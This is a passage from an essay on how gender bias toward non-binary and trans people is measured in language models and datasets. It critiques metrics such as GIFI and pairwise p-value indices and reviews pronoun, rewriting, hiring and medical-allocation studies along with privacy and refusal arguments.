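An auditor who compares everyone with men will correctly report that the program favours women, and one who compares everyone with non-binary people will correctly report that it puts women at a disadvantage. A third might compare women with everyone else, in which case the result depends on how the other two groups' rates are averaged. Their simple average is 50%, the same as women's rate, so women seem to get neutral treatment. If the average is weighted by group size, and non-binary people make up 1% of applicants while the rest are half women and half men, the rate for everyone else is 40.4%, because nearly all of them are men, and women are 9.6 points ahead.

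Publishing the three rates solves most of this problem, because readers can then calculate whichever gap they need. A single gap is enough only if the researcher explains why its reference group is the right one.

The largest gap, here 20 points, needs no reference group and has a simple meaning, since no two groups are further apart. But small groups inflate it. If there were eleven groups of 20 applicants, each with a true chance of 50%, luck alone would put the highest and lowest groups about 35 points apart on average.

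A third option is to average all the pairs, which gives 13.3 points in the example. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, use a version of this in a study of hiring. For each pair of genders they calculate 1 minus the p-value, then combine the results:

bias = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × sum of (1 − p) over all pairs

As printed, the sum counts every pair twice, so the result is double the average. More seriously, a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. If a model hires 53% of women and 50% of men, 1 − p is about 0.54 with 300 decisions for each gender and about 0.98 with 3,000. The measured bias would almost double even though the model's bias is the same. The formula can compare prompts tested on the same number of decisions, as Gerszberg and colleagues do, but not studies of different sizes.

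### How GIFI builds one index

In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) combine seven scores for language models into one number from 0 to 100. They test "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns.

| Score | What the model does | What counts as fair |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | Continues a text about someone with a given pronoun | Equal accuracy for every pronoun |
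| Sentiment | Continues a sentence such as "Xe went to the store" | The same tone for every pronoun |
| Toxicity | Continues the same kind of sentence | The same toxicity for every pronoun |
| Similarity | Continues the same kind of sentence | Similar content for every pronoun |
| Stereotypes | Continues "My friend likes running" | Every pronoun appears equally often |
| Occupations | Continues "My friend is a doctor" | Every pronoun appears equally often |
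| Mathematics | Solves a problem about someone with a given pronoun | Equal accuracy for every pronoun |

The index is the plain average of the seven, multiplied by 100. For pronoun recognition and mathematics, the formula is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation of the accuracies ÷ mean of the accuracies)

The pronoun score would be 0.71 for a model that is right 90% of the time for "he" and "she" but 30% for "xe", and 1 for a model that is right 2% of the time for all three. Halving every accuracy leaves the score unchanged, although Shan and colleagues write that it reflects accuracy as well as evenness. The toxicity score has the same flaw, since a model that insulted everyone equally would get the best possible score.

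For stereotypes and occupations, the ideal is that every pronoun appears equally often:

score = 1 − average over all prompts of the sum of (share of each pronoun − 1/G)²

G is the number of pronoun sets, which is ten rather than eleven because Shan and colleagues leave "they" out of these two scores. A model that always chose "he" would score 0.1. A model that used only "he" and "she", equally often, would score 0.6. To score 1, a model would have to use neopronouns for eight friends in every ten, which no group of English speakers does. Because "they" isn't counted, a model that used "they" for 98 friends out of 100 and "he" for the other two would score 0.1, the same as a model that always chose "he".

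The index ranked GPT-4o, Claude 3 and DeepSeek V3 among the best of 22 models, and GPT-2, Llama 2 and Vicuna among the worst. The separate results are more informative than the ranking. Claude 4, for example, did well on pronoun recognition and sentiment but poorly on stereotypes. When the prompt did not specify a gender, no model used a neopronoun. "They" rarely exceeded 30% of pronouns in the sentences about hobbies and traits, or 10% in those about jobs. Several newer models favoured "she". In the sentences about jobs, Claude 4 used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. A two-gender test would have detected the imbalance between "she" and "he" but not the near absence of other pronouns.

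### Using the pronouns a person asks for

Models that never produce a neopronoun unprompted may still use one when told that a person goes by it. Hossain and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences. The first states a person's pronouns, for example that Aamari's are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself. The second leaves a gap, as in "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?", which the model must fill with a pronoun from one of the eleven sets. The team generated 3.8 million test items from 500 first names, five grammatical forms and ten sentences for each form.

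The models, all small by today's standards, filled the gap correctly 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Random guessing among the eleven options would be right about 9% of the time, slightly more often than the models were with neopronouns. One reason is that neopronouns were rare in the models' training text. In one large training corpus, masculine pronouns were 220 times as common as the forms of "xe". Twenty worked examples in the prompt raised the best accuracy for neopronouns to 64.7%.

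*Do They Understand Them?* repeated the test in July 2025 on five newer models. The table compares average accuracy without worked examples:

| Model | "He" and "she" | "They" | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2023 models | 76% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 | 87% | 94% | 74% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 24% | 31% |

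The two best models no longer showed the gap found in 2023, and Claude was slightly more accurate with neopronouns than with "he" and "she". Rare words therefore don't have to remain a barrier. DeepSeek's row shows why accuracy gaps should be reported together with accuracy levels. DeepSeek got most answers wrong, but the gap alone would make it look biased against people who use "he" or "she". Worked examples raised its overall accuracy from 27.8% to 88.5%, so its errors probably came from misinterpreting the task rather than the pronouns.

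Filling a gap right after an explicit declaration is easier than most writing. Kotek and colleagues tested a task closer to everyday use. A hundred people wrote 640 short texts, such as messages and emails, about a person referred to as "he", "she" or "they", or without a pronoun. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the texts as journalism or comedy. The researchers counted it as misgendering when a model changed a gendered word to one for a different gender, and as gendering when it introduced "he" or "she" where the text had "they" or no pronoun.

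When the text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. A social worker whose gender the text never mentioned became a "nice lady". One text said that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", and the rewritten version changed this to "her husband", apparently on the assumption that only a woman has a husband. In the few cases where a model removed a gender, the person was always a man in a neutral job or one that people don't associate with men, such as florist.

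Kotek and colleagues left out neopronouns because none of their writers used them. Their texts still expose a problem that the gap-filling test could not detect. GPT-4o can follow a declared "they" almost perfectly but still replace an undeclared "they" with "she".

### Why the results point in different directions

Tests of associations and decisions give more confusing results, because the same models seem to favour gender minorities in one task and penalise them in another.

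Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, adapted the chatbot word test of Bai and colleagues. Seven models had to choose between "transgender" and "cisgender" (identifying with the gender assigned at birth) instead of Julia and Ben. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the word test most assigned more of the negative words to "transgender", in both English and Spanish, especially for appearance, risk and truthfulness.

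The team then asked the models to give a medical appointment to one of two patients, one cisgender and one transgender. The OpenAI and Google models favoured the transgender patient for HIV tests and mental health care, while most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology. One model denied a transgender patient an ultrasound on the false premise that gender-affirming treatment had made it unnecessary. If a model chose the transgender patient 80% of the time for HIV tests and 20% of the time for gynaecology, its average would be 50%, the same as an unbiased model's. Both preferences can harm trans people, the first by treating them as a source of infection and the second by delaying their care. When the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, the preferences weakened but did not disappear.

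In the hiring study, Gerszberg and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, 120 real CVs under different names. Some names were typical of women or men, while others were neutral and came with "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, though most offered women slightly less pay. Hiring showed no consistent pattern for applicants with "(they/them)". The models generally rated these applicants' qualifications highest, but some offered them higher pay than men and others lower. The researchers suspect that the models may not have understood "(they/them)". If so, the lack of a pattern is not evidence of fair treatment. The experiments come from a 2024 thesis, so they also provide little evidence about current models.

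Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, found that language models favored non-binary people. They took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and wrote 27 versions of each, changing the pronouns or adding phrases such as "as a woman" or "as a non-binary person". Nine models judged each version fair or unfair. Sentences about non-binary people were judged fair most often, followed by those about women and then those about men, and most models shared this order.

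Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine models, shows how the choice of reference group can change whether a model seems to favor women. It judged sentences about women "fair" 9.3 percentage points more often than sentences about men, but 4.2 points less often than sentences about men and non-binary people combined. The exact figures are less reliable than the order of the groups, because the paper prints the same gaps between non-binary people and the other two groups for Grok 4 and for a small Llama model, which looks like a copying error.

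Being favoured in this test is a doubtful advantage. Half of the original sentences were unfair, such as "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible", and several models tended to call unfair sentences fair. Most models were also less accurate for non-binary people than for women or men, so some of the favourable verdicts were mistakes. The comparison was also uneven, because a sentence about a man could say "he", whereas its non-binary counterpart said "They, a non-binary person", which draws attention to identity. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that models have learned to connect non-binary people with fairness because texts about them often discuss equality, but did not test this explanation.

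Differences in wording could reconcile some of the findings, however. A model may associate an explicit phrase such as "non-binary person" with debates about equality, while "(they/them)" after a name may have little effect on it. The word "transgender" is a different cue, and the study that used it did not cover non-binary people. Many trans people are women or men, so a bias against trans people need not extend to everyone outside the two categories.

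The tests also differ in what they count as good behaviour. A model that rewrites a text without any pronoun passes Kotek and colleagues' test, but Shan and colleagues count a missing pronoun as a failure. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored badly on their test partly because nearly half of its answers contained no pronoun. Whether language models are biased against non-binary people therefore depends on the task, the cue and the model.

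### Twenty-one professors

Data about real non-binary people are scarce, although researchers can invent as many sentences about them as they like. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) studied whether a program that guesses people's occupations from their online biographies was more or less confident in the right answer depending on how closely a biography followed the gender norms in the data. The main data set had 397,340 biographies with "he" or "she". To add non-binary people, the researchers collected biographies with "they" and neopronouns, and read 2,000 of those with "they" by hand to remove the ones about groups. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 biographies left. It had 21, compared with 10,677 for professors who used "she".

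For those 21 people, the correlation between gender norms and the program's confidence was between 0.29 and 0.36, depending on the method. For professors referred to as "she", it was between −0.02 and 0.11. The program might therefore rely on gender norms much more for non-binary people. But with 21 people, a correlation must reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant, whereas about 0.02 is enough with 10,677. If the measured correlation is 0.35, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.68, so the study can't show that the effect exists or rule out a large one.

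A random sample would have to be very large to fix this. At the 0.14% rate in Canada's census, a survey would need about 286,000 people to find 400 who are non-binary. At the 3% rate Pew found among Americans under 30, a survey of that age group would need about 13,300. Recruiting through LGBTQ organisations is cheaper, but the people it reaches may differ from those who avoid such organisations.

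Collecting more data also reduces privacy. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has seven who are non-binary, and publishes average pay by gender for each of its five departments. Some of those averages will probably be one person's salary, and colleagues could easily work out whose. Statistical offices usually merge small groups to prevent this, but that brings back the umbrella category and hides the differences that the longer list was meant to reveal. Researchers can sometimes avoid merging identities by combining data from several years or employers, so that each identity has enough people to report separately.

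### Does a longer list fix the categories again?

A critic of binary tests might object that a test with eleven pronoun sets still sorts people into fixed categories, and the history of these tests supports the objection. *MISGENDERED*, its 2025 update and GIFI all use the same eleven sets, with neopronouns from a single list published in 2022. Hossain and colleagues left out pronouns based on nouns, names or emojis because few people use them, and did not include cases where a person uses both "they" and "she". The two later teams reused this selection, much as bias researchers had reused the word lists of 2017.

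Scoring people by degree also leaves the categories in place. Cheng and colleagues scored each biography on how closely it followed gender norms, which reveals differences among women that a comparison of women with men would miss. But their program learned those norms from biographies labelled "she" or "he", so it could measure a non-binary professor only by their resemblance to one of those groups.

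*MISGENDERED* tests whether a model uses the pronouns a person has declared. This kind of test can avoid a fixed list, because a researcher could declare a pronoun that nobody has used before. Only a model that had learned to follow declarations, rather than just eleven pronoun sets, would pass. The test could also cover fluid gender by having a person use "she" in one message and "xe" in a later one. None of these studies does this, though it fits the call by Weber and colleagues for evaluations that allow for change.

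The method doesn't work for every question. An auditor checking whether an employer pays one group less than another has to fix the groups, at least for that calculation. The objection is a good reason to treat the list of categories as temporary and to let people describe themselves in their own words before anyone groups their answers. But a longer list can still be better than one with two categories. With only two, the Canadian survey of academics would have hidden the group that reported the most unfair treatment.

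### Refusing classification

Some people would prefer not to appear in any category. Weber and colleagues want researchers to seriously consider letting people opt out of language technology altogether, as well as making it more accurate.

The strongest argument for refusal is that a label may later pass to someone who misuses it. In 2025, the records of Americans who had asked for an X in their passports passed to an administration that rejects the category. A person who gives a researcher the same information has to trust everyone who may hold the data in future. Research on models can also be misused. *GKnow* looks for the parts of a language model that process gender, and warns that someone could use those parts to make words for one gender more likely at the expense of others.

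Refusing to predict gender may also lose little where a system has no need to know it. A program that writes "Dear Alex Smith" cannot choose the wrong title, and a translator that offers every available gendered form leaves the choice to the user. In such cases, removing gender from the task prevents misgendering more reliably than predicting gender accurately.

The main reply is that unmeasured harm is hard to correct. A recruiter can penalise an applicant for seeming neither male nor female whether or not the form has a box for it, and without data the applicant can't show that this happens to others too. Progress with neopronouns modestly supports this reply. In 2023 Hossain and colleagues reported that models handled neopronouns poorly, and two years later the best models had nearly perfect scores. Nobody has shown that the test caused the improvement, since the newer models were better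 at almost everything, but without it both the problem and the change would have been hard to notice.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the tests above don't classify real people. Aamari and the patients waiting for an appointment are invented. Someone who objects to labeling real people can accept a test of how a model treats invented ones.

When a study involves real people, researchers can ask for their gender and let them decline to answer, but refusals may distort the result. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-binary employees answer a survey and 30% of them report discrimination. The other 40 don't trust the employer enough to answer, and 60% of them have experienced discrimination. The true rate is 42%, but the survey shows 30%. If the employer reports only the 30%, its employees' distrust makes it look fairer than it is, so the number of refusals should be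 reported with the result.
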